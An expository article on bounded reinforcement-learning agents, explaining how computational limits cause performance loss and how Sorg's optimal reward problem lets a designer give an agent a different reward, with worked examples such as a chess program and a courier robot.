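# Bounded agents: how computational limits cause performance loss, and why a designer may give an agent a different reward

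## Agents, rewards and the two uses of a reward function

A bounded agent is a decision-making program that falls short of the best possible performance at its task because of some limit on how it plans, remembers, models the world or learns. Practical agents nearly always have such limits. The obvious remedy is to relax them with more computation or a better model. Researchers have also studied leaving the limits in place and giving the agent a different goal from the designer's, which can sometimes achieve more of what the designer wants.

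This work belongs to reinforcement learning, the part of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can find good behaviour guided only by a stream of numerical rewards.

### States, actions and returns

The agent is the part of a system that makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and then receives a reward, which is a single number. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The state of the environment is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, and here it is only the battery charge, high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also return to its base and recharge. Each can earns a reward of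 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy.

The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the total of its rewards from now on. Most work discounts later rewards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

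Here $G_t$ is the return from time $t$, $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives 100 steps after $R_{t+1}$ counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it counts for less than 0.01%. Discounting also keeps an endless sum finite. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Some studies instead use the average reward per step or the undiscounted total over a fixed number of steps.

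An exercise in the same chapter shows that the best action can depend on $\gamma$. From a starting state the agent can go left, which gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the way back, or right, which gives 0 immediately and 2 on the way back. Going left is better when $\gamma$ is below 0.5, and going right is better when it is above 0.5.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical description of problems like these. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to next state $s'$ with reward $r$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto regard this as a restriction on the state more than on the world, since the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

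In a partially observable MDP, the environment still has such a state, but the agent does not see it. Instead, the agent gets an observation that fits several states, as when a robot's camera cannot show what is behind a closed door. Memory then becomes useful, and its complete form is the belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states given everything the agent has observed.

### Values and the Bellman equation

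The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy. The action-value function does the same for each pair of a state and an action: it gives the expected return if the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as that of every other policy in every state, and a finite MDP always has at least one. Its action values, written $q_*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

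$$q_*(s,a) = \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} q_*(s',a') \,\bigr]$$

The sum covers every next state $s'$ and reward $r$ that could follow action $a$ in state $s$, weighted by probability. The term $\max_{a'}$ selects the best action $a'$ available in the next state. The value of an action is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation, averaged over the possible outcomes. In the left-or-right exercise with $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation gives about 9.47 for going right and 8.67 for going left. An agent that already has these values can choose the action with the largest value without looking ahead.

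An exact solution is hard to obtain because it requires accurate knowledge of $p$, states with the Markov property and enough computation to finish. Backgammon meets the first two conditions but not the third, because it has about $10^{20}$ states. Sutton and Barto estimated that an exact solution would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day.

### Planning agents and learning agents

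Before it acts, a planning agent uses a model of how actions change the environment to predict where each action leads from the current state, and where each further action would lead from there. It adds up the discounted rewards along each path. This amounts to unrolling the right-hand side of the Bellman equation a few layers deep, and the number of layers is the planning depth. The designer can supply the model, as with the rules of chess, or the agent can estimate it. In several experiments in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010), the agent estimates the probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state as the fraction of past tries in which it did.

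Q-learning, the best-known method without a model, works directly on value estimates. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. After every step it adjusts the entry for the action it has just taken:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\bigr]$$

The bracket is the Bellman expression with one actual outcome in place of the average over possible outcomes. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and every entry starts at zero. The first reward of 1 raises a single entry to 0.1. When the agent next passes through the state before that one, the entry there rises to about 0.01. Information about a reward spreads backwards one step at a time, so a reward at the end of a long sequence of actions takes many repetitions to affect the first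 action. The agent must also try actions that look worse, or it may never find out that they are better, so it usually acts at random a small fraction of the time. Given unlimited experience, and under standard conditions, the table converges to $q_*$, but real agents stop well before that.

Many agents combine the two approaches, learning a model from experience and then planning with it. In all of these agents, reward and value differ but are easy to confuse. Reward comes from a function outside the agent's control, while value is the agent's own prediction of future reward and changes as the agent learns. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), compare reward and value to what psychologists call primary and secondary rewards. Evolution builds primary rewards into an animal, which acquires secondary rewards by learning what predicts the primary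 ones.

### Judging the agent and guiding it

In ordinary reinforcement learning, one reward function has two uses. The designer uses it to evaluate agents, preferring the one with the higher expected return. The agent uses it to guide its behavior. A planner adds up the rewards, and Q-learning uses them to update its table. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan, points out that this arrangement assumes the agent and the designer should have the same goals. Sorg and colleagues call this a confound and remark that researchers seldom ask whether the assumption is a good one. Abel and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit Sorg with the distinction and describe the guiding role as laying "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task efficiently.

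When the two uses call for different reward functions, each function needs its own name. The designer's reward represents what the designer wants, and the designer uses it to judge the agent. The papers call it the "objective reward". The agent's reward is the function the agent plans or learns to maximise, which the papers often call the "internal reward".

In practice, an agent's reward is as much a design decision as its learning rate. The standard diagram of reinforcement learning shows reward arriving from the environment. Sutton and Barto place it there because the agent must not be able to change it at will. Sorg accepts that boundary but considers who builds the part outside the agent. An external judge that sends out suitable numbers rarely exists, so the designer usually writes the code that computes the reward, along with the rest of the machine.

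The judging job carries an assumption of its own, that a reward function can express what the designer wants in the first place. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it can. They start from preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, together with a discount that may also vary with them, can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility:

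- any two prospects are comparable;
- preferences do not run in circles;
- mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them;
- for any prospect ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good.

The fifth axiom, which concerns time, requires that placing the same experience before two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that experience. A designer who cannot rank two outcomes, as opposed to being indifferent between them, violates the first axiom, and no reward function of this kind can capture that designer's goals.

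Designers also misjudge what they want. Sorg imagines a self-driving car whose designer penalises crashes and rewards arrival. The car then drives on the shoulder because the reward function doesn't penalise it. A large literature deals with such failures to write down the designer's reward correctly. In the work on bounded agents, the designer's reward is taken as given and correct, and the question is whether the agent should still have a different one.

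### The chess example

Sorg illustrates the idea with a chess program whose designer wants it to win as often as possible. The direct choice is to reward wins and punish losses, but this feedback comes only at the end of each game. If a planner looks four moves ahead and no line of play ends the game within those moves, every line has a total reward of zero and the planner has no basis for choosing. A Q-learner learns slowly from the same reward because the result of the game has to propagate back through dozens of positions. An additional reward for capturing the opponent's queen gives both agents useful feedback much sooner. The designer still judges the program only by its wins.

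Sutton and Barto also use chess as an example but give the opposite advice. They write that a chess agent should be rewarded only for actually winning, because an agent rewarded for captures might find a way to take pieces "even at the cost of losing the game". They think the designer should use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how, and should put knowledge about how to achieve it into the agent's initial policy or initial value function. Sutton himself had departed from this rule in 1990. Sorg recounts that he gave an agent in a changing environment extra reward for actions it had not taken recently, so that it would keep checking whether the environment had changed.

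The two pieces of advice suit different players, so they conflict less than they seem to. A program that could search every line to the end of the game would gain nothing from a bonus for capturing the queen, and might well play worse with it when the winning move was to leave the queen alone. A weak program cannot search that far, so material is a useful sign of who is winning. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) gives some support for the claim about weak programs. It examined what chess agents represent internally as they train on small boards, and found that the agent on the four-by-five board quickly developed a representation of material imbalance. The paper's explanation is that for very weak players, whose moves are close to random, extra pieces mean control of more squares and so a better chance of winning.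 This shows that material matters to weak play, but not that a reward for captures would have improved the agents. Sorg's chess program is a thought experiment, so it does not show this either.

It is now common to train an agent on one reward and judge it by another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists using reward as the only evaluation metric among common mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-player combat game where success is measured by win rate, with +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Baseline algorithms could not learn to play well from that signal, so in training the agent receives a weighted sum of the damage it inflicts and the damage it suffers, plus a bonus for winning. This training reward is still meant to rank any two players, on average, in the same order as their win rates. The literature on bounded agents, by contrast, allows the agent's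 reward to rank behaviours differently from the designer's if the designer ends up better off.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) first formulated this separation explicitly in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. In their evolutionary setting, a fitness function scores an agent's whole history, as reproductive success scores an animal's life, while a separate reward function drives the agent's learning from moment to moment. The best reward function is the one that produces the highest expected fitness across the environments the agent might face, and it need not resemble fitness. Designers had already been altering their agents' rewards for years to encourage curiosity or speed up learning, but they had no stated criterion for which alteration was best. Sorg moved the formulation from evolution to engineering by replacing natural selection with a designer, and named the designer's search for the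 best reward function the optimal reward problem. *RDA* (2026), on the automatic design of rewards from a designer's instructions, still builds on the 2009 definition and keeps the score that judges a policy separate from the reward that trains it.

Separating the two uses of a reward function raises two questions. Where does a bounded agent's loss of performance come from, and when does giving the agent a reward other than the designer's reduce that loss?

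## What makes an agent bounded, and how its performance loss is measured

An agent's performance loss is how far its score falls below that of the best possible agent in the same environment. The size of the loss depends on what the designer means by "best possible". It could mean the best agent that a particular machine can run or the best with unlimited computation, and this best agent may or may not know the environment in advance.

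### The agent as a set of design choices

Sorg defines an agent by its behaviour alone, as a mapping from histories (everything the agent has observed and done so far) to probabilities for its next action. A planner and a lookup table that always choose the same actions after the same histories are therefore the same agent, even though the planner does far more computation.

Designers usually get such a mapping by choosing a reward and a mechanism, rather than by writing it down directly. Sorg writes the resulting agent as $G(R, \theta)$, where $R$ is the agent's reward and $\theta$ stands for every other choice, such as whether the agent plans or uses Q-learning, how far ahead it looks, how fast it learns, and what it remembers. With the same $\theta$, a different $R$ can produce quite different behaviour.

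When this agent acts in an environment $M$, it produces a history $h$. The designer judges that history by $U_O(h)$, its return under the designer's reward. Since chance affects what happens, the agent's score is an expected value:

$$J(R,\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,U_O(h) \;\big|\; h \sim M\langle G(R,\theta)\rangle\,\bigr]$$

The expression $M\langle G(R,\theta)\rangle$ stands for the random history that results when the agent acts in $M$.

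Let $\bar\Theta$ be the set of all possible designs, which together cover every mapping from histories to action probabilities. A real designer searches a smaller set, $\Theta$, partly because the machine's memory and processing time limit how deep a planner can look, and partly because designers tend to prefer architectures that have worked before. Sorg restricts the set further by considering only agents that try to maximise some reward.

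### Four agents and the gaps between them

Varying the set of designs and the set of rewards gives four agents. In the table, $R_O$ is the designer's reward and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards the designer is willing to try. Each entry is the highest score achievable with the given sets of designs and rewards.

| | Restricted designs | All designs |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | Bounded agent with the designer's reward: $\max_{\theta\in\Theta} J(R_O,\theta)$ | Unbounded agent with the designer's reward: $\max_{\theta\in\bar\Theta} J(R_O,\theta)$ |
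| Best available reward | Bounded agent with the best reward: $\max_{R\in\mathcal{R},\,\theta\in\Theta} J(R,\theta)$ | Unbounded agent with the best reward: $\max_{R\in\mathcal{R},\,\theta\in\bar\Theta} J(R,\theta)$ |

Most of the ordering holds because the best result in a set is at least as good as the best result in any part of it. Every design in $\Theta$ is also in $\bar\Theta$, so the score never falls from left to right. It also never falls from top to bottom, as long as $\mathcal{R}$ includes the designer's reward.

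This leaves open how the bounded agent with the best reward compares with the unbounded agent that has the designer's reward, because neither search contains the other. But $\bar\Theta$ already includes the behaviour that scores highest on the designer's reward, so the unbounded agent has nothing to gain from a different one. The two unbounded agents therefore score the same, and all four fall into line:

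$$J_{\text{bounded, designer's}} \;\le\; J_{\text{bounded, best}} \;\le\; J_{\text{unbounded, designer's}} \;=\; J_{\text{unbounded, best}}$$

The performance loss is the unbounded agent's score minus the bounded agent's score with the designer's reward. Mitigation is the part of that loss that the best reward recovers. It can be zero, because the bounded agent may score no higher with the best reward than with the designer's.

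The 2010 paper by Sorg and colleagues contains a slip on this point. Its table has six agents, labelled A to F, because it also includes designs that the designer prefers but has not optimised. The paper conjectures that agents E and F perform equally well. E is the bounded agent with the best reward and F is its unbounded counterpart, so the conjecture would mean that a good reward always recovers the entire loss, which the paper's own experiments contradict. The reason given for the conjecture, that unbounded agents can already maximise the designer's reward, fits C and F, the two unbounded agents. Sorg's dissertation states outright that C and F perform equally well.

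Measuring the loss is harder than defining it. Finding the best design in a large set $\Theta$ is usually intractable, so the experiments fix one representative design and vary only its reward. If a better design was available within the same limits, the measured loss overstates the loss caused by those limits. The unbounded agent can also be hard to build. In one experiment, the agent cannot tell where it is inside a dark room. Instead of building an unbounded agent for comparison, Sorg used the best agent that walks around the room, which can only understate the loss.

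### Which shortfalls count

Limiting an agent's design does not reduce its performance if the agent can still produce the best behaviour. In one of Sorg's test environments, a simulated bird searches for worms on a small grid and never has to look more than eight steps ahead to find a reward. A planner that looks eight steps ahead is therefore "in effect unbounded" there. On a larger grid, the same program could perform far below the best possible level. Whether an agent is bounded in this sense depends on both its program and its environment.

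Performance loss includes reward the agent misses by forgetting or misusing observations, but not reward it misses because it never had them. Suppose the bird cannot see a worm until it lands on the same square. An unbounded agent must then search too, because no mapping from histories to actions can use information that is absent from the history. Its advantage is that it remembers which squares it has checked since its last meal and plans accordingly.

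Not knowing how the environment works is a separate cause of performance loss. The best possible agent is defined for a given environment $M$, so its design is already fitted to $M$. In a fixed maze, for example, it walks straight to the exit on its first attempt. Even a perfect learner with unlimited computation has a performance loss by this standard, because it starts without knowing the layout.

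The usual remedy is to give the designer a probability distribution over possible environments, so that no design can have the answer built in. Singh, Lewis and Barto did this in their original 2009 formulation. Sorg uses a single environment but shows that the two formulations are equivalent, since a random draw at the start can determine which of several worlds the agent is in.

Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors and stays there for ten attempts, each worth 1 if the agent picks correctly. An agent fitted to one particular arrangement scores 10 in that arrangement. If a fair coin decides the arrangement, the best possible agent guesses once and then knows the answer, so it scores 9.5 on average. An agent that forgets each attempt as soon as it is over averages 5. Its loss is 4.5, measured against the best possible agent. No design could avoid losing the other half point, because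 no agent can know the right door before its first attempt.

Given a distribution over environments, the best possible agent is a Bayes-optimal learner. It keeps track of how probable each environment is and weighs the information an action would provide against the reward it would earn. This generally takes too much computation to be practical. Sorg can therefore treat slow learning as another effect of limited computation, because the designer would use the Bayes-optimal learner if a machine could run it. The drawback is that the loss now depends on the distribution, so two designers with different expectations about the world will measure different losses for the same agent.

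### Simon and bounded rationality

A version of this problem appeared much earlier in economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Simon (1953) proposed a model of rational choice for "organisms of limited computational ability". He published a paper with the same title in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1955, and named the subject "bounded rationality" in 1957.

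Simon observed that theories of choice usually place the constraints in the environment, and he suggested that some of them lie "within the skin" of the organism. An animal's capacity for calculation limits what it can choose, much as its top speed limits what it can do. Treating calculation as a constraint in this way is close to restricting $\theta$ to $\Theta$.

In Simon's account, however, such an organism looks for an option that is good enough. His example is a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as very satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. If offers come one at a time, the seller can take the first that meets this standard, which Simon calls the aspiration level. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A chess player can likewise look for a clearly won position and stop on finding one, without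 ranking every move. For two combinations of about eight moves each, Simon found that he needed to examine only about 100 lines of play.

Simon admits that the seller would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000. The three grades are a cruder goal than the seller's real one, but they are useful because a person with limited abilities can act on them. So the idea of deciding by a simplified payoff was there from the start, although Simon offered it mainly as a description of people.

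Simon also distinguished calculation from information. In his model, a person may know only roughly which outcomes each option could lead to, and may use resources to find out more. The model has no standard for comparing ways of deciding. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian pointed out that the best aspiration level could be calculated for certain problems, but that Simon's approach allowed no changes to the agent's structure.

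### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian wanted a standard that real programs could meet. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected value given what it has observed, and takes no time to work out which action that is. Many AI programs are built only to find the right answer eventually. A chess program of this kind will choose the right move, but may take $10^{50}$ times too long and lose on the clock.

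One could instead ask the agent to find the best use of its thinking time for each decision. But that is a calculation too, often harder than the original problem, and it uses up the same time. Russell and Subramanian concluded that designers should optimise the program as a whole. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program scores at least as well as any other program that its machine can run:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

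In this formula, $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $V$ is the expected value of running program $l$ over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ with known probabilities. Some program always meets this standard, because the comparison includes only programs the machine can run.

In one example, a machine has three procedures for choosing an action. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an expected reward of 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds, and the machine then acts on the best procedure it has finished.

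Running the third procedure alone yields 0.7 if the deadline comes after 7 seconds and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Running the first procedure and then the second is better. This yields 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, which has probability 0.5, and 0.5 if it falls after 7 seconds, which has probability 0.3. The expected value is therefore $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Running the second procedure alone does equally well, and no program does better.

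The same example can be used to separate the loss due to lack of speed from the loss due to lack of information. If the machine knew each deadline in advance, it could always start the best procedure that would finish in time, and its average score would rise to 0.37. A machine that could run the third procedure instantly would score 0.7 without knowing the deadline. The bounded-optimal program has a performance loss of 0.45 relative to this faster machine, even though no better program exists for its own machine.

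Russell and Subramanian then simulated a mail sorter that reads postal codes with neural networks while letters arrive at irregular intervals. The sorter could choose from 40 networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. The advantage grew when arrival times became more variable. A designer who had considered only single networks would have wrongly attributed the 7% loss to the hardware instead of the narrow range of designs considered.

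Their work also suggests measuring performance loss by how much faster a computer would have to be to make up for it. They built a general program that has no information about when deadlines are likely to fall and tries procedures suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn. In the three-procedure example, this program on a machine four times as fast always does at least as well as the best sequence on the original machine, and at times only equals it. A fourfold increase in speed is therefore enough to make up for the missing information. A designer who can buy a faster computer may find this measure more useful than a loss in units of reward.

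Sorg compares his approach with Russell and Subramanian's. The reward-maximising programs that a machine can run are among all the programs it can run, so Russell and Subramanian's best agent does at least as well as his. He argues that considering only reward-maximising programs need not reduce performance, because he proves that, for one kind of planner, any policy the designer wants will result from some reward. However, such a reward function may have to do the computing that the planner cannot. Sorg acknowledges that his analysis leaves out the computation needed to produce the reward, but a comparison on a fixed machine would have to include it.

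### Agents with finitely many states

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, define boundedness with no reference to performance. Their bounded agent has a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a policy defined on those internal states, and an update function:

$$s_t = u(s_{t-1},\, a_{t-1},\, o_t)$$

The agent's new state $s_t$ depends only on its previous state, its previous action and the latest observation. The state includes everything the agent carries forward, such as its memory, learned parameters and settings. The agent's size is the number of states it can be in. A program with one kilobyte of memory has at most $2^{8192}$ states. Because this number is finite, the program cannot keep a complete record of an endless history.

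By this definition, every agent that anyone has built is bounded, apart from a technicality about agents that use true randomness. Abel and colleagues mention DQN and MuZero, two well-known systems that learned to play games. The depth-8 planner on the worm grid is also bounded, though it has no performance loss there. The definition limits an agent's memory but not its speed, which was Russell and Subramanian's main concern. Because the update function can be any function, an agent with few states may perform a calculation of any difficulty between steps.

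Abel and colleagues also propose a quantity called distortion, which comes closer to a test for harmful limits. It is the largest difference in future performance between two occasions when the agent is in the same internal state. If the difference is large, the agent is treating two situations with different prospects as the same. They show that in a fully observed environment, an agent that always stores its latest observation has zero distortion, while a Q-learning agent with a cruder representation can have positive distortion.

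To measure how much an agent loses, the designer has to compare it with a better one. Distortion does not measure this loss. An agent that always pulls the worst lever on a row of slot machines has zero distortion, because its prospects never change.

### Agents smaller than their world

These definitions leave open whether boundedness is temporary. If computers keep improving, $\Theta$ may one day be large enough. But under the big world hypothesis (Javed and Sutton, 2024), the world is much bigger than any agent in it, so an agent may never have the capacity to learn the optimal solution and does better to keep adjusting an approximate one.

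Researchers have usually modelled bounded agents by imposing a limit by hand, for example on memory, computation or energy use. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues argue in *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) that such limits are often arbitrary and make it harder to study what happens as agents grow. They instead derive the limit from the agent being part of its environment. Their environment is a computer that can run any algorithm, made up of identical small parts that each respond only to their neighbours. One example is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on an infinite grid switch on and off according to the cells around them. An agent is a finite region of this environment, and the environment's own rules carry out the agent's computation.

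An agent that is part of its world has finitely many internal states, however large the designer makes it, so there are always some sequences of observations and actions that it cannot produce. In Sorg's terms, its $\Theta$ is always smaller than $\bar\Theta$. The unbounded agent is therefore a purely theoretical standard, like AIXI, which is an idealised agent from the theory of universal artificial intelligence and cannot be run on any computer.

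An agent that cannot produce every behaviour may still have no performance loss, because the designer may not want the behaviours it lacks. For example, a thermostat is much smaller than its world but may still do its job as well as the designer's reward can measure.

Lewandowski and colleagues get a stronger result by giving the agent a goal they call interactivity. Interactivity is the complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus the complexity that remains once the past is known. It is high when the agent's behaviour is complex but predictable from its experience. They prove that an agent's capacity limits the interactivity it can reach. They also prove that, for a version of interactivity that an agent can estimate, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal.

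The second result depends heavily on the choice of goal. The estimated version compares a learner's prediction errors with those of a frozen copy of itself, so an agent whose predictions stop changing automatically scores zero. The theorem does not apply if the designer's objective is instead to have worms eaten or letters sorted. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity may have the capacity to learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that maximises an ordinary reward.

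In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions, and extra capacity did not always help. A standard deep nonlinear network failed to sustain its interactivity, while a deep linear network, which is a simpler kind of function, sustained it and improved with more layers. The number of states or parameters an agent has is therefore a poor guide to its loss unless the learning method can use them.

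## Why a designer may gain by giving the agent a different reward

A designer who cannot remove an agent's limits can still choose the reward the agent tries to maximise. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward that makes the limited agent score as high as possible on the designer's own reward.

### The optimal reward problem

In the notation of the previous section, Sorg defines the best reward as

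$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,U_O(h) \;\big|\; h \sim M\langle G(R,\theta)\rangle\,\bigr]$$

The designer wants the reward $R$ that maximises the score $J(R,\theta)$. To find it, the designer builds the agent with each candidate reward, lets it act, and evaluates the resulting histories by the designer's own reward. The average of these evaluations is the candidate's score, and the candidate with the highest score is $R^*$.

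A candidate reward affects the score only through what the agent does. An agent can collect a lot of its own reward and still score badly, because $U_O$ does not count that reward.

The set of all functions from histories to numbers is too large to search, so Sorg's experiments limit the search set $\mathcal{R}$ to families of rewards with a few adjustable numbers. The best reward in such a family may not be the best possible. The best reward also depends on the agent, the environment and the designer's reward. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait test, where an agent can learn to catch fish or settle for eating the bait, a longer lifetime was enough to change the best reward.

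### What the guarantee covers

The best reward, $R^*$, never scores worse than the designer's own, $R_O$, as long as $\mathcal{R}$ includes $R_O$. This is because $R^*$ maximizes $J(R,\theta)$ over all $R$ in $\mathcal{R}$, so $J(R^*,\theta) \ge J(R_O,\theta)$.

The proof uses no facts about the agent or the environment, so the guarantee is very general, but it is also weak. It does not ensure an improvement, because $R^*$ may be $R_O$ itself. It also holds only on average, so the agent with the better reward can still do worse on a particular run.

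In practice, designers have to estimate scores from a limited number of trials. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true score, the reward that looks best can be worse than the designer's own reward, $R_O$, by as much as $2\varepsilon$. The gap is largest when the estimate is $\varepsilon$ too high for the reward that looks best and $\varepsilon$ too low for $R_O$.

An unbounded agent's behaviour already scores highest on the designer's reward, so the designer gains nothing by giving it a different one. An agent that plans perfectly can still be bounded in this sense if it discounts future reward and the designer does not, as is often the case with Q-learning agents. In the left-or-right exercise from the first section, each round trip takes two steps. Going left gives a reward of 1 on the first step, and going right gives a reward of 2 on the second. A perfect planner with $\gamma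 = 0.4$ values the later reward at 0.8, so it always goes left and averages 0.5 per step. If the designer raises the agent's reward on the right from 2 to 3, the planner values it at 1.2 and goes right. Under the designer's original reward, the average then doubles to 1 per step.

### The courier and the dark passage

A false prediction can have the same kind of remedy, as an invented example shows. A courier robot carries parcels between two buildings, and the designer's reward is −1 for every minute of the trip. The direct route is a dark passage. A robot that can keep track of its position in the dark gets through in 6 minutes, while one that can't wanders for 40 minutes on average. The route around the passage takes 10 minutes.

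This courier cannot keep track of its position, but its model wrongly predicts that the passage will take 6 minutes. Since 6 is less than 10, it enters the passage and scores −40 on average.

The designer now changes the courier's reward by adding a 5-point penalty for entering the passage. The courier still believes that the passage takes 6 minutes, but it now predicts that it would lose 11 points by taking the passage and 10 by going round, so it goes round and saves 30 minutes. The designer's score does not include the penalty, and the courier never incurs it.

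| | Designer's reward | Designer's reward plus the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Courier that loses its position | Enters, scores −40 | Goes round, scores −10 |
| Courier that keeps track | Enters, scores −6 | Goes round, scores −10 |

The best possible courier scores −6, so the limited courier has a performance loss of 34. The charge reduces this loss by 30. Given the same charge, a courier that can keep track of its position also compares 11 with 10 and goes round, so it scores 4 points lower than it would without the charge.

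For this one trip, any charge above 4 would do. The size matters more if the courier runs many errands and the length of the way round varies. Suppose the way round takes 20 minutes on another errand. With a charge of 5, the courier compares 11 with 20 and enters the passage, which takes 40 minutes on average. A charge of 34 would prevent this mistake by bringing the predicted time plus the charge up to that average. The limited courier would then choose correctly however long the way round was.

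### The argument and its weak points

The general case for giving a bounded agent its own reward has four premises:

1. An agent's behaviour depends on its reward and its limits together.
2. With the designer's reward, this agent behaves poorly.
3. Another reward would make it behave better by the designer's measure.
4. The designer can find that reward.

Each of these can be false for a particular agent.

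Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how a perfect planner behaves over an endless future, because it changes the discounted total of every course of action by the same amount. But a Q-learner whose table starts at zero may behave quite differently. If every step gives a slightly negative reward, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it explores more widely. Some limits, though, prevent reward from affecting behaviour, so no reward can improve the agent. For example, a planner that looks zero steps ahead always chooses at random.

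A limit also doesn't always lead to poor behaviour. If the way round took 50 minutes, the limited courier would be right to enter the passage, though for the wrong reason. And when an agent does behave poorly, the cause may be its other settings. A Q-learner with a badly chosen learning rate may need a better rate more than a new reward. Singh and colleagues allowed for this in their 2010 experiment with food boxes, described below, by trying a coarse range of learning and exploration rates with every reward and keeping the best result for each.

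Sorg himself raises the most awkward objection, which is to the third premise. An agent that is bad at maximising the designer's reward will generally be bad at maximising other rewards too, so it isn't obvious why a new reward should help. But the agent need not be good at maximising its new reward, as long as its behaviour scores better on the designer's reward than before. Suppose the courier also misjudges the way round, which takes 12 minutes instead of the predicted 10. It then does worse on its new reward than it expected, but it still scores −12 on the designer's reward instead of −40.

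The objection does hold for an agent that is equally bad at everything. If the courier took 40 minutes by any route, no charge would help. Reward design steers an agent away from situations it handles badly and towards those it handles well, so it helps only if the agent's abilities are uneven. Sorg and colleagues therefore expect the benefit to be greatest at some intermediate level of limitation, and to shrink towards zero as the agent becomes either unbounded or so limited that it acts more or less at random.

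The fourth premise seems to require the designer to know the answer already. A designer who knows that the courier gets lost for 40 minutes could correct its model instead of changing its reward, and the corrected prediction would help exactly as much as a penalty of 34. When such a correction is practical, it is better because it doesn't distort the agent's goal. But sometimes the agent's model can't represent the missing fact, or planning with a better model would take too much computation.

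The designer also does not need to know why a reward works. Singh and colleagues found theirs by simulating the agent with each of 54,000 candidate rewards and comparing the scores. This method requires a simulator that resembles the real environment. It also requires computation, which the argument so far has left out.

### Is reward design just programming?

A designer can write a reward that dictates every action. Let $\pi$ be any policy that prescribes one action $\pi(s)$ in each state $s$, and define

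$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that always takes the prescribed action has a return of 0, which is the highest possible. Taking any other action lowers the return, so $\pi$ is the only optimal policy.

The planner will take the prescribed action at any search depth from one step upwards, even if its model is completely wrong. In the last layer of its search, the best action in every state is worth 0. One layer earlier, each action is therefore worth only its immediate reward, because the continuation is worth 0 whatever state the model predicts. The same holds at every earlier layer.

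A Q-learner whose table starts at zero also learns the policy quickly. The entry for the prescribed action stays at 0, and the entry for any other action becomes negative the first time the agent tries it. So apart from random exploration, the agent takes each wrong action at most once in each state.

One objection is that this result is trivial. If, for any behaviour, some reward produces it, then it is unsurprising that some reward produces better behaviour in a bounded agent. A designer who can write down $R_\pi$ already has $\pi$ and could install it directly, without the planner. On this view, the courier's charge is a roundabout way of writing "do not enter the passage".

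The objection also casts doubt on the idea that a reward leaves the agent's limits in place, because a reward function can do computing that the agent cannot. If $\mathcal{R}$ were unrestricted, the designer could choose a reward function that tracks the courier's position in the dark and penalises every wrong turn. The courier would then get through in 6 minutes.

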